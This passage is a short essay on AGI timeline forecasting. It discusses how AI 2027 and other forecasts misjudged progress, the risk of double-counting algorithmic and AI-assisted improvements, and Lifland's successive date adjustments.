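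But *AI 2027* was too fast on most of its predictions for 2025, and the superexponential curve published with it predicted that AI would reach a four-hour time horizon much too early. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how quickly opinion changed. Its host recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year, but timelines were already shortening by the time he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

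Many of the forecasts that proved too slow were wrong for the same reason: algorithms improved faster than expected, and then AI began to help improve them. A forecaster who has since added both effects to the model would count them twice by also moving each new date earlier to correct for the past errors.

Lifland's adjustments show how hard it is to correct for undiscovered errors. The bugs in the 2025 model supported his choice of a later date. He again chose a later date in August 2026, but the next error found seems to have been in the opposite direction.
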